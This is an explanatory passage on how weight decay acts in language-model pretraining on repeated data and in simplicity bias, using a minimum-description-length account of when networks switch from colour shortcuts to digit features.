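D'Angelo and colleagues found that when a language model sees each text only once, decay acts mainly through the effective learning rate. This changes when text is scarce and the model must train on it repeatedly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to use a fixed amount of text, such as 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With standard settings, more passes and larger models eventually led to overfitting. The best decay was about 30 times the usual value, and with well-tuned decay the loss on new text kept falling as the models grew.

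This looks much more like the classical role of a penalty. It also roughly fits the Bayesian formula λ = 1/(2nσ²), although the formula doesn't apply exactly because these models train with AdamW. Kim and colleagues measured loss, not complexity, so we can't tell from their results whether the stronger decay produced simpler functions. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models lowered the loss further, so even a well-tuned penalty on a single model did not provide all the benefit of averaging.

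### When the simpler function is the wrong one

Even if weight decay favours simple functions, the simplest function that predicts well may rely on a shortcut. For example, a classifier of water birds and land birds can do well by looking at the background. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) studied how the function a network picks changes with the amount of data. They assume that the network minimises the length of a two-part message, which describes the function and then encodes the labels. Musat used the same quantity to compare weight decay with Solomonoff's prior. Describing a given function takes a fixed number of bits, while encoding the labels takes more bits as the number of training examples grows.

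In one of their tasks, the network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5, and the digit's colour gives the right answer 75% of the time. Encoding the labels takes 0.81 bits each with a network that uses only colour, and no bits with one that reads the digit perfectly. If the digit-reading network takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the total message, network plus labels, is shorter with the colour network up to about 1,230 examples and shorter with the digit-reading network beyond that.

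More data can also make a network less reliable. In another task, 15% of the labels were wrong, so reading the digit could give at most 85% accuracy. Each image had a small watermark from one of two sets of 50 patterns, and the set determined which colour went with which label. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could therefore use the watermark and colour to predict even the wrong labels. Networks relied most on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data. This made them more accurate on similar images, but they would fail on images with new watermarks.

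Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the prediction itself partly depends on how networks learn. Marty and colleagues estimated each function's description length from how many examples a network needs to learn it, so "simple" here means that this kind of network can learn the function from few examples.

The study did not vary weight decay. Every run used AdamW with learning rate η = 0.001 and decay coefficient κ = 0.0001, so decay shrank the weights by one part in ten million per step. Over 100,000 steps, it would shrink a weight by only 1%. The preference for simple features in these networks almost certainly came from something else, such as the architecture or gradient descent.

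A standard L2 penalty would not produce the same pattern anyway. If software averages the loss over the examples and keeps λ fixed, the network should read the digit instead of the colour when

λ(R_digit − R_colour) < average loss with colour − average loss with digit

where R is the representation cost. The number of examples does not appear, so adding data of the same kind doesn't change which of these two functions has the lower penalised loss. To get a switch like the one Marty and colleagues observed, λ would have to shrink in proportion to 1/n, as it does under a fixed weight prior.
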